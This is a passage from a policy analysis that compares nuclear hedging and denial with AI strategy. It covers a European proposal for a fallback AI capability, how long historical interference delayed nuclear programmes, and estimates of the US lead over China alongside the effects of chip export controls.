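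Whether Iran's experience counts against the theory depends on whose view of restraint matters. If the adversary's view matters, Iran's experience doesn't count against the theory, but the theory becomes less useful to a government deciding whether to hedge, because it can't know in advance what its adversaries will believe. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work*, Fuhrmann (2026) still considers Japan, Germany and the Netherlands the best-placed countries. All three are American allies, so it is hard to tell how much of their safety comes from latency and how much from the alliance.

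Zimmt (2026) writes in *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons* that since the strikes, Iranians have debated whether their nuclear doctrine is still valid. Levite and Dalton think Iran's leaders could reasonably compare their fate with that of North Korea, which built its bomb, and conclude that stopping short left them exposed.

### Europe's proposed AI hedge

Ward-Jackson and McBride propose something close to insurance hedging for Europe. Japan hedges this way by relying on American protection while keeping the ability to build nuclear weapons in case that protection fails. Under the proposal, Europe would use American AI models and keep the capacity to replace them with a "good enough" one if it lost access.

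The proposal is a compromise between two positions in the European debate. Supporters of "strategic autonomy" want Europe to build its own technology from chips to software, but Ward-Jackson and McBride think Europe can't afford to. Economists such as Luis Garicano want Europe to concentrate on adopting AI quickly, wherever it comes from. Ward-Jackson and McBride mostly agree with Garicano but object that concentrating on adoption would leave Europe with no fallback in a crisis.

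Under the proposal, a group of willing countries would begin without waiting for the whole European Union to agree. Each would need at least one institution that already brings together people who know how to build and adapt open models. In France this could be Mistral, and in Germany the Sovereign Tech Agency, a public body that supports open-source software. Britain could expand its Incubator for AI, its AI Security Institute or both.

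The plan has five elements:

1. A flagship programme, in a permanent laboratory, would distil and adapt the best open-weight models again and again, so that the skills stay current.
2. Governments would invest in high-quality specialist datasets and shared computing, with enough capacity on their own soil for serious training.
3. They would develop people who understand every stage of making a model, from preparing data to testing and deployment, and get them working together across borders.
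4. Public bodies would buy some open-source AI and practise switching between suppliers, so that replacing a model in a crisis would be routine.
5. The governments would agree in advance on what counts as a crisis. Candidates include sudden export restrictions or a loss of access to foreign models that disrupts critical sectors. Once a trigger occurred, they would rapidly scale up their work and, if necessary, build a full general-purpose model.

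Ward-Jackson and McBride compare this to the spare industrial capacity that governments can expand in wartime. They expect most of it to be useful in peacetime too, because the same engineers would help European companies build specialised products. This is an advantage over a nuclear hedge. Levite and Dalton note that a threshold state's fissile material lasts, but its facilities, skills and staff deteriorate unless it pays to maintain them.

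### Keeping up with a moving target

How well the reserve keeps its value depends on whether Europe wants a model of fixed ability or one that keeps up with the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used in frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year, while algorithms become about three times as efficient. If Europe wants a model of fixed ability, the same chips could train it in about a third of the time a year later, provided European engineers knew the new methods.

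If Europe wants to stay a year behind the leaders, however, the reserve loses value quickly. Matching last year's best model would take about a fifteenth of the compute that the leaders now use, because their runs have grown fivefold in a year and algorithms have improved threefold. But the compute needed to stay a year behind grows fivefold every year. A reserve that could train such a model in one month this year would need five months next year and about two years the year after. Since a dollar buys only about 1.35 times as much compute each year, Europe would have to multiply its spending by roughly 3.7 every year.

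A fixed standard would probably suit office work but not cyber defence. Ward-Jackson and McBride don't choose between the two standards, although the plan's cost depends on the choice.

A state that downloaded new open-weight models, as the plan's first element assumes, would avoid most of this cost as long as other developers kept releasing them.

### Getting chips in a crisis

Ward-Jackson and McBride list sudden export restrictions as a possible trigger, but restrictions on American models could easily come with restrictions on American chips. If so, Europe could use only the chips it already had. Even without chip restrictions, other countries that lost access to the models would be trying to buy chips at the same time, and a new site would take about a year to build.

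Training a modest replacement is the easier part. The cluster Mistral has announced, equivalent to about 45,000 H100s, could complete a final run the size of Kimi K2.5's in about four days. If the final run uses a tenth of all research computing, as at OpenAI, the full effort would take about six weeks.

Running the model for everyone who had lost access would be much harder. OpenAI alone has roughly 830,000 H100-equivalents left after research and training, most of which presumably serve its customers. The Mistral cluster is about 5 per cent of that size. In a crisis, Europe would probably have to ration its replacement, with hospitals, the armed forces and power companies ahead of ordinary businesses. The plan should ideally list who gets access first.

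### Whether a latent model deters anyone

Ward-Jackson and McBride say that AI latency would provide deterrence but don't explain how. Fuhrmann's three mechanisms don't apply well to AI. Deterrence by proliferation works because other governments fear one more nuclear state. The United States would have much less reason to fear a European model about as good as those anyone can already download. Delayed attack would require a replacement model strong enough to do serious damage, for example by hacking, and a "good enough" model would probably be weaker than those of the country it was meant to deter. Doubt could matter between the United States and China, since each might worry about what the other has kept secret, but the possibility of a secret European model seems unlikely to deter anyone.

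The hedge could deter in a simpler way, by denial. In his chapter, Fuhrmann distinguishes deterrence by punishment, which threatens to hurt an attacker, from deterrence by denial, which makes an attack less likely to achieve its aim. If Europe could replace American models within weeks, a threat to withdraw them would be weaker, and a government would have less reason to make it. This would work only if other governments knew that the replacement existed and was good, so Europe should test its plan in public.

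Deterrence also cannot prevent disruptions that aren't aimed at Europe, such as Anthropic's withdrawal of its two most advanced models in June 2026. A working replacement would have limited the damage.

### Where national programmes fit

Narang's types cover nuclear weapons. The placements in the next table are inferences from what five countries have built or agreed to, and none of their governments describes itself in these terms.

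| Country | What it has | Closest type | Where the type doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Several companies training near the frontier, and a growing supply of domestic chips | Sprinter | Export controls slow it down, and American accusations of covert distillation make some of its companies look more like hiders |
| United Arab Emirates | American chips, in return for export controls and limits on work with China | Sheltered pursuer | The protector supplies the main input and can stop |
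| Singapore | A state-backed programme that adapts American and Chinese open-weight models | Technical hedger | It depends on others continuing to release models |
| France | An experienced developer, Mistral, with a large cluster announced | Insurance hedger | Mistral is already building and selling models |
| Britain | Many researchers, a small public cluster and an institute that tests models | None | It has capacity but no clear plan for a model of its own |

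The UAE probably fits Volpe's account better than Narang's. It is rich enough to look like a valuable partner to either the United States or China, and it gave the United States assurances about China in exchange for chips. With Pakistan, by contrast, the United States overlooked a nuclear programme it did not want.

Britain fits what Levite and Dalton call latency. They use the word more narrowly than most scholars, for capabilities that a state has accumulated without planning to create a weapons option. Narang's six types describe strategies, so they don't cover such a state.

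A bigger problem for the typology is that private companies control much of the capacity. A few American companies hold most of the world's AI compute, and the most important developer in France is also a private company. Companies such as Japan's utilities have a role in nuclear latency too, but a utility has no business reason to turn plutonium into a bomb, whereas AI companies make their money by building and selling the most capable models they can. A government could decide to hedge in AI and find that its companies had built frontier models anyway. It could also count a company's chips and engineers as part of its reserve, only for the company to move them abroad or sell itself to a foreign buyer.

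The word "hedging" also suggests that a state is choosing to hold back, but most countries without a frontier model can't afford one. A rough test is whether the country would build one if someone else paid for it, as Singapore and France probably would.

Nuclear hedgers also have a legal reason to stop short. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most states to acquire nuclear weapons but, as Levite and Dalton explain, it doesn't define exactly what acquiring one means. A state can therefore get very close without clearly breaking the treaty, but going further would breach it. No comparable treaty forbids a state to train a frontier model, so a government that can afford one gains little by stopping just short. If governments agreed to limit AI training, states would have a reason to hedge by staying within the limit while keeping the chips, staff and software needed to exceed it.

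## How much time denial bought in the nuclear cases

States that did want a bomb usually had a rival trying to slow them down. After 1945 the United States tried to slow the Soviet Union, with the advantage of being the only country that had the weapon.

### The American monopoly

In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who led American wartime science, told the secretary of war that any country with good scientific resources could reach the American position in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviet Union to need up to 20. He doubted that the Soviets could find enough good uranium ore, and with British help was buying up the best foreign supplies, mainly from the Belgian Congo. By 1948 the CIA's forecast lay between the two, with the first Soviet bomb expected in mid-1950 at the earliest and most probably in mid-1953. CIA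 analysts repeated those dates on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. That test came just over four years after the first American one.

The United States tried to deny the Soviets both ore and knowledge. Soviet forces found about 100 tonnes of uranium in Germany in 1945, which Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, thought saved about a year. The Soviets then opened mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device was a close copy. The historian David Holloway thought the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence. By that estimate, espionage saved two or three years, though other estimates are nearer one or two. Even perfect secrecy would probably have extended the four-year American monopoly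 to no more than about seven years. One reason espionage didn't save more time is that the Soviets could make little use of a stolen design until they had enough uranium to run a reactor and make plutonium.

Britain and China each built a bomb after losing a partner's help. Congress ended wartime nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, and Britain tested a bomb in 1952. The Soviet Union decided in 1959 not to give China a sample bomb and withdrew its specialists in 1960. China tested its own bomb in 1964. Both countries had already learned a lot from their partners, so starting from nothing would have taken them longer than these four to six years.

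### What a delay does to a project

Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2009), in *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project*, used Harney and colleagues' schedule of 196 tasks to work out how a rival could best slow a weapons programme. In their model, the rival picks a few tasks to delay, for example by embargo or sabotage. The builder sees the delays and adjusts by choosing among three enrichment technologies and spending extra to speed up the tasks that are most urgent. A computer searches for the delays that set the project back furthest once the builder has adjusted as well as it can.

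A hypothetical project shows why the adjustment matters. A state needs 24 months to build an enrichment plant and then 12 months to enrich its uranium. Work on the weapon itself takes 20 months and can run at the same time. Final assembly takes four months and needs both the uranium and the finished components. The state can speed up only one task, cutting either four months from plant construction or eight from the weapon work. It speeds up the plant and finishes the project in 36 months. The weapon work is done a year before final assembly starts.

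A rival can embargo parts for the plant, which adds six months to its construction, or interfere with the weapon work, which adds 24 months to that work. In the last column of the table, the builder also has a plant design that avoids the embargoed parts and takes two months longer to build.

| Rival's action | Builder keeps to its plan | Builder moves its money | Builder can also change the design |
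|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 months | 36 months | 36 months |
| Embargo on plant parts | 42 | 42 | 38 |
| Interference with weapon work | 48 | 40 | 40 |
| Both | 48 | 46 | 42 |

If the builder doesn't react, delaying the weapon work sets the project back the most, even though that work is off the critical path. A 24-month delay uses up the 12 months of slack and adds another 12 to the project. If the builder notices and moves its money, it loses only four months. The embargo delays the project by six months however the builder spends its money, or by two if another design is available, because an embargo can't delay a builder longer than the best way around it would.

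In Brown and colleagues' full model, the builder finishes in 260 weeks if nobody interferes. Two well-chosen delays raise this to 356 weeks if the builder never notices them, and to 348 if it notices and re-plans everything. It can't avoid the delay by switching technologies because one of the delayed tasks, filling the linked enrichment stages with uranium gas, is part of all three.

Delaying more tasks adds less and less time. If the builder has a budget of $380 million, delaying one task extends the project to 316 weeks and delaying two extends it to 350, but delaying four extends it only to between 368 and 387. After two delays, an extra $100 million would save the builder about ten weeks. If the builder bought highly enriched uranium instead of making it, the project would still take 208 weeks without any delays, because the builder also needs facilities to turn the uranium into a weapon.

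The costs in the model are fictitious, and the rival has an unrealistic advantage because it learns which enrichment technology the builder has chosen before it has to act. Both sides also know how long every task will take. *Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks* (Gutin, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2015) relaxes that assumption by making the project's duration uncertain. The most useful result for other cases is probably the proportion by which two good delays lengthened a five-year project, which was about a third, or 20 months.

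### Export controls

American officials tried to deny other countries gas centrifuges long before the machines could enrich enough uranium for many bombs. According to the National Security Archive (2015), Washington stopped a company in occupied Germany from selling centrifuges to Brazil in 1954. In 1960 the staff of the US Atomic Energy Commission recommended classifying the technology. Neither secrecy nor export rules stopped A. Q. Khan from taking centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s. Brazil announced in 1987 that it could enrich uranium with its own technology. The 33 years between the blocked sale and that announcement can't all be credited to the ban, since Brazil was not trying hard for most of them.

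Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly every state could now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that exporters could control. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on declassified American and British government studies. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp adds that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. In a passage of the article quoted in Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, Kemp writes that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant able to enrich one bomb's worth of uranium a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and cost perhaps $20 million.

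Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, reports in his sympathetic review *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help. This is strong evidence that controls can't prevent enrichment but weaker evidence about how long they delay it, because the count leaves out states that tried and failed. In the Pacific Northwest laboratory's study, 11 of the 18 countries never produced material with centrifuges.

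Kemp accepts that controls cause delay. A state that can't buy centrifuges has to develop them and then spend time finding out why they break, and it may have to settle for slower machines. If controls halve the output of each centrifuge, the enrichment stage takes twice as long with the same number of machines, though the state can shorten it again by building more. None of these sources gives a figure for the total delay.

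### Sanctions

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that counting how often sanctions stopped weapons programmes already under way makes them look like a failure, because the count leaves out governments that the threat of sanctions deterred from starting. Suppose ten governments would like a bomb, and six of them depend heavily on American trade or protection. Those six expect sanctions and never start. The other four have little to lose, so they start anyway and continue under sanctions. Counting only the sanctioned programmes would show four failures out of four, even though the threat deterred six of the ten governments.

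Miller uses statistics on a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American sanctions episodes, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan to test how sanctions affect nuclear programmes. After Congress made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s, they didn't halt existing programmes, but they deterred countries from starting new ones. Since then, only inward-looking governments with few ties to the United States have tried to start one. The main weakness is that nobody can observe a programme that never began, so the result depends on how well the statistics predict which states would otherwise have started one.

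Sanctions therefore seem to buy little time against a government that has already decided to build, unless they lead to a deal. In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a later commentary for the think tank CNAS, Miller credits a 1994 agreement with freezing North Korea's plutonium programme for eight years. That is longer than most estimates of the delay caused by a bombing raid. But North Korea secretly began enriching uranium during the freeze, after the United States had delayed promised benefits. Miller worries that such episodes make sanctions less effective, because a government that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to hold back. Iraq and Libya both gave up their programmes, and the United States later helped to overthrow both governments.

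### Strikes and sabotage

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. The first, a British raid on a plant in Norway, failed (Fuhrmann, *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*). Wartime attacks generally achieved less than peacetime ones, because the attackers often missed or didn't know where the important sites were. The two peacetime attacks, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, delayed the targets' programmes only modestly.

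Even the effect of the raid on Iraq, the most famous of the 16, is disputed. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said in 2002 that it had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years. Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005) quotes the political scientist Dan Reiter's conclusion that it caused no substantial delay and may have sped Iraq up. The American report on Iraq's weapons, written after the 2003 invasion, found that the loss of the reactor pushed Iraq towards secret uranium enrichment. *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans, 2012) argues that Iraq had no dedicated weapons project until the raid. Saddam Hussein responded by releasing the country's best nuclear scientist from house arrest to run one.

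Some of the delay from a strike comes from how suppliers react. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, note that France refused to help Iraq's programme after the 1981 raid. They expected Iran to be a harder target because it had spread its sites out, might have secret ones, relied less on foreign help and had the people to rebuild quickly. Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that strikes worked best well before a bomb was near, which is when attackers have the weakest legal case. Syria fits that finding well, since it had a single reactor under construction and doesn't seem to have replaced it.

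Sabotage avoids some of the political consequences. Stuxnet, a computer worm, damaged Iranian centrifuges and forced Iran to replace about a thousand of them around the end of 2009. Some American officials later put the delay at 18 months to two years. Sceptics replied that Iran's output of enriched uranium soon recovered and kept growing. Both sides could be partly right if Iran was not rushing for a bomb at the time, since it would have lost machines and time without missing any deadline.

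The strikes of June 2025 produced the widest disagreement of all, partly because the estimates measured different things.

| Source | Estimated setback |
|---|---|
| Leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency | A few months |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | Months until Iran could enrich some uranium again |
| The Pentagon, in July 2025 | One to two years, probably nearer two |
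| John Ratcliffe, director of the CIA | Years to rebuild several key sites |
| Israel's Atomic Energy Commission | Many years |

Both estimates could be right, because Grossi was talking about restarting some centrifuges and Ratcliffe about rebuilding whole facilities. The most important unknown was Iran's stock of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs with further enrichment. For the rest of 2025, the IAEA couldn't verify where it was. Iran had already done most of the enrichment work, so a hidden plant one-fortieth the size of the old one could have finished one bomb's worth in the time the old one needed to make it from natural uranium. If the uranium survived and Iran could reach it, the shorter estimates look more plausible.

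Nobody can now check the estimates against Iran's recovery because Israel and the United States began a wider campaign in February 2026. As of the end of 2026, Iran has no known bomb, which is consistent with every row in the table because Iran may not have tried to build one.

### Bad management as the rival explanation

Hymans thinks outsiders give denial too much credit. *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the 2012 book behind the article, lists 17 projects in which a state decided to pursue a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began in 1970 or later, three succeeded, in about 17 years on average, six failed, and Iran's was still undecided. If projects had been equally likely to succeed in both periods, the chance of all six failures falling in the later one would be about one in a hundred. The 17-year average is much less reliable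 because it covers only three projects, which took South Africa five years, Pakistan 18 and North Korea 29. North Korea's figure would be 26 if Hymans had counted its first test, in 2006, as a success.

The slowdown is surprising because the technology was getting easier. Most of the later states had already run a research reactor when they started their weapons programs, unlike the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. Hymans rejects the Non-Proliferation Treaty as the main cause because its controls became formidable only in the 1990s, at least 20 years after the slowdown began. Money doesn't explain it either, because oil-rich Libya and Iraq failed while China succeeded during a famine.

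Hymans thinks the kind of state that tried to build nuclear weapons changed. The early builders left scientists enough freedom to work well, even in Stalin's Soviet Union. Many later ones had weak institutions and leaders who bullied their experts. In 1987 Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, asked an Iraqi engineer how long the first centrifuge would take. The engineer thought it would take two years, but was afraid to say so and promised one. Kamel allowed 45 days, and the rotor cracked on its first test run. After ten years and $1 billion, Iraq had made no weapons-grade uranium. Sagan took Iraq as a warning that outsiders can miss a programme close to success, whereas Hymans thinks outsiders mistook well-equipped buildings for a working team. Libya bought everything Khan was selling, and inspectors later found much of it still in its packing crates.

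Forecasters have repeatedly predicted an Iranian bomb too early. Most official American and Israeli estimates in the 1990s predicted one by 2000, and forecasters then moved the date to 2005, 2010 and 2015. The CIA made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union, predicting its first bomb almost four years too late. Forecasts that ignore management will tend to be too late for well-run states and too early for badly run ones.

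Mismanagement and denial are hard to separate because each makes the other worse. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), Kamel's reliance on black-market suppliers exposed Iraq's centrifuge programme to foreign scrutiny. Kemp also thinks technology controls worsen the problems of states that can't run a research programme. Miller's findings also complicate Hymans's argument. If sanctions persuaded states such as South Korea and Taiwan to stop, the later group would consist of isolated states that cared least about sanctions and were probably worse managed too. The slowdown would then look like the result of bad management even though denial had helped to cause it.

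The best way to tell the explanations apart is to compare projects that faced similar denial under different management. Pakistan and Libya both relied on Khan's designs and foreign suppliers, but only Pakistan built a bomb, which supports Hymans's explanation. Iraq supports it too, because progress stalled after Kamel took over, although export rules had barely changed. The opposite comparison needs well-managed projects under light and heavy controls, but very few well-managed projects faced heavy controls. South Africa is the closest case. It succeeded in five years while governments were becoming less willing to supply it, but it enriched uranium with its own technology.

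Project records could help show whether denial or poor management caused a delay. Denial should have left workers waiting for parts or making substitutes, while poor management should have left them repeating failed work and changing plans, even on tasks that needed nothing from abroad. North Korea's failed 2006 test looks more like a management problem, since it came after the country had already made its plutonium. Few governments publish such records, so historians usually have to rely on engineers' memories.

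### What carries over to AI

Denial seems to have delayed capable, determined states by a few years at most. The Soviet Union, Britain and China each built a bomb within about four to six years of a monopoly beginning or a partner's help ending. Single acts of interference caused delays of between nothing and about two years, judging by estimates for Stuxnet and the 2025 strikes and by Brown and colleagues' model, in which one well-chosen delay sets the builder back 13 months. The estimates of 15 years or "many years" come from people with a stake in the attacks.

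Countries such as Libya and Iraq are poor guides to a rival in AI. The main rival, China, already trains models near the frontier, so other states can't count on bad management to delay it as it delayed the later nuclear projects. The early group of nuclear states is a better comparison, but it contains only seven states, and most of them faced little organised denial.

The nuclear figures may also be too low. They come mostly from states determined enough to keep going, and leave out governments that gave up in advance because they expected sanctions. The Soviet Union had to find more ore, which is much simpler than copying an advanced chip factory, so a state cut off from chips may need longer to replace its suppliers.

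Other differences suggest shorter leads in AI. Theft could help a follower more than Fuchs helped the Soviets, because stolen weights are ready to run. Some kinds of interference also matter less because the AI frontier keeps advancing. A strike that delays a bomb by two years postpones a permanent change in the balance of power, whereas an AI follower that loses two years to an embargo can often skip ahead by copying newer methods when it resumes.

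## How long the American lead over China is and what chip controls add

China is the country most likely to catch the United States in AI. Its companies publish many of their best models, so outsiders can measure how far behind they are much more easily than they could measure a secret bomb programme. Even so, estimates made in 2026 put the American lead at between about six weeks and about eight months. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) divides the AI industry into eight layers and rates models as the only one in which China is level with the G7 countries and their partners.

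### Why the measurements disagree

Most of these estimates measure the raw lead, not the catch-up time. Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Release dates explain some of that range, because the lag grows by a month every month until a Chinese company releases a better model, then drops suddenly. Estimates made just after a big Chinese release will therefore put the lead close to its shortest.

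The choice of tests matters at least as much. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, estimated in May that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier and performed much like OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and included two that DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained on. V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent on a public mathematics contest, but on a private test that asks a model to rewrite software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and V4 Pro 44 per cent.

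CAISI combines its test results on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times better, and it would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI works for a government with a stake in the result, but its figure is probably more accurate than DeepSeek's, because a developer can choose which tests to report.

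Stanford's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7 per cent in March 2026, on its user-voting leaderboard. The percentage means very little because the scale has no natural zero. The leading model scored 1,503, so 2.7 per cent is about 40 points. On the scale such leaderboards normally use, a 40-point lead means that voters prefer the leader's answer about 56 per cent of the time. Several models can probably now answer many of the voters' questions well, so the votes are weak evidence of how the models compare on the hardest tasks.

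Even two measurements on the same index can be hard to compare, because a lag in months depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, and Epoch AI puts the gap in ability at eight points. That is about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. When the leaders speed up, the same gap in ability corresponds to fewer months, although the follower hasn't come any closer.

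### The argument over Kimi K3

These problems all came up in July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. On the company's own list of 35 tests, K3 beat OpenAI's week-old GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's five-week-old Fable 5 on 12. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought K3 could narrow the gap with the United States to "weeks".

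In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated the lag on two indices and got very different answers.

| | Artificial Analysis's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|
| Raw lead over Kimi K3 | 1.5 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Raw lead on the longer trend | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |
| When Chinese models overtake, if the trends continue | late 2027 | never |

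Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, bases 58 per cent of its index on agent tasks and short coding problems. Epoch's index gives more weight to harder tests, and K3 did worse on those. On Epoch's difficult mathematics test, K3 scored below an OpenAI model that was seven months old. scaling01 thinks the Artificial Analysis index is a good guide to everyday usefulness and Epoch's is a better guide to general ability. Epoch's index is more relevant for estimating a lead in frontier AI, though K3's score on it was preliminary.

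The American lead can also be measured by hacking ability. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months before them, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at turning software flaws into working attacks but, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it couldn't complete the hardest levels. By October, Epoch AI put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind at hacking, so the gap may have stopped narrowing.

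The autumn figures are as mixed as the summer ones. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that it matched an American model on a new index after 93 days. On Artificial Analysis's index, it was still 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models, which the article doesn't name. The article also reports that Amazon took 177 days to match Fable 5. The two lags concern different targets, but a lag of a few months is normal between American companies too, and the American lead over China is really the lead of two or three companies over everyone else.

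### What the companies hold back

Testers usually date a model from its release, but its developer may have been using it for months by then. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, from 24 February 2026. Selected partners got it on 7 April, and the public got the comparable Fable 5 in June. Measuring the lag from February makes it six weeks longer than measuring from April, and three and a half months longer than measuring from June.

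scaling01 also thinks that by July, American companies were holding back their newest and largest models because the rules for releasing them were unclear, which made K3 look closer to the frontier than it was. More thorough safety testing in the United States might add another month to the hidden part of the lead. Chinese companies hold models back as well, but probably for less time. That could change. EconoTimes has reported on a document attributed to DeepSeek that sets three tiers for releasing models, according to how they compare with the strongest open-weight model and with the global frontier.

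K3 scored well below Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview didn't change the backward-looking estimate for K3, but it does matter for a forward-looking one. On Epoch's index, scaling01 projects that a Chinese model will match Mythos Preview in about March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's release, with a range of nine to 14 months. This projected lag differs from catch-up time because it assumes that both countries continue on their recent trends, and some of the Chinese progress in those trends came from American models.

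### The controls in December 2026

American policy mostly tries to lengthen the lead by limiting China's computing power. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Since November 2023 a company with a Chinese parent has needed a licence for them even if its data centre is in another country. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, the Commerce Department repeated this rule in May 2026 because it had stopped enforcing a different one and some exporters might have thought this one had lapsed too.

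In January 2026 the government loosened one part of the policy. It began reviewing each application to sell China chips of the H200's class separately, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. These chips were one generation behind Nvidia's best when the United States began considering such sales. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the sales may not take factory capacity away from American orders. The licences could still matter a great deal, because a large enough purchase would outweigh years of China's own chip production, according to the Council on Foreign Relations estimate cited earlier.

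A second group of controls covers the machines that make chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) tightened these controls in December 2024, partly by extending American rules to more equipment that other countries make with American technology. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell China the machines that print the finest circuits.

Smuggling weakens the chip controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials were investigating for supplying computing power to Chinese customers. The Commerce Department reportedly stalled for months before it put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November, along with six other companies in South-East Asia.

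Until November, though, a Chinese company could rent American chips in someone else's data centre instead of smuggling them. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, said providing computing power over a network was not an export. The agency confirmed that view in 2014, when few people were thinking about AI training.

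Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, closes most of this gap. Its main provisions are:

- Anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. Officials will decide case by case.
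- Data centres that already do this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future chip exports.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because the government sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. American companies operating in those countries are exempt if their suppliers report the sales.
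- Chip designers in restricted countries have fewer ways to get advanced chips made by factories elsewhere.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for a significant amount at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. It applies to the total that one data centre, or a group of linked ones, supplies to Chinese companies. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 760 H100s would take about seven months to complete a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's. The limit leaves room for experiments and small models, and a company could rent below it from several unconnected data centres, but it rules out a large run.

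The rule exempts chips used for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. This could prove important because the same chips can train a language model. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also formally removes an export control category for the weights of AI models, part of a 2025 rule that the government never enforced. The public can comment on the new rule until 19 January 2027, so its details may change.

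### Turning the compute gap into months

Rhodium Group estimates how these choices could change the compute gap, the ratio of the computing power installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese companies. In its first scenario, President Trump takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent computing power from the big American cloud providers. The gap peaks at 7x in 2027. By 2030 it falls to 5x, or to 3x if China also scales up its own chip production.

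In the second scenario, the United States strictly enforces the controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The gap in 2027 rises from 6x to 12x. By 2030 it reaches 17x if Chinese chip production grows slowly and falls to 5x if it grows quickly.

A simple assumption converts these ratios into time. If computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, a country that has a third as much as the leader has what the leader had about 1.6 doublings ago, or nine and a half months. The formula is:

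months = 6 × log₂(gap)

This gives the third column of the table. The fourth column also accounts for better methods, which Epoch AI estimates triple effective computing power each year. Computing power that doubles every six months grows fourfold a year, so the leader's effective computing power grows about twelvefold a year. If the follower learns the new methods as soon as the leader does, only its chips hold it back, and a 12x gap in computing power puts it 12 months behind. All figures are rounded to the nearest half month.

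| Rhodium's scenario | Compute gap | Months, counting only chips | Months, if methods spread at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027, without stricter enforcement | 6x | 15.5 | 8.5 |
| 2027, transactional | 7x | 17 | 9.5 |
| 2027, strict enforcement | 12x | 21.5 | 12 |
| 2030, transactional, fast Chinese chip growth | 3x | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 2030, transactional, slow Chinese chip growth | 5x | 14 | 8 |
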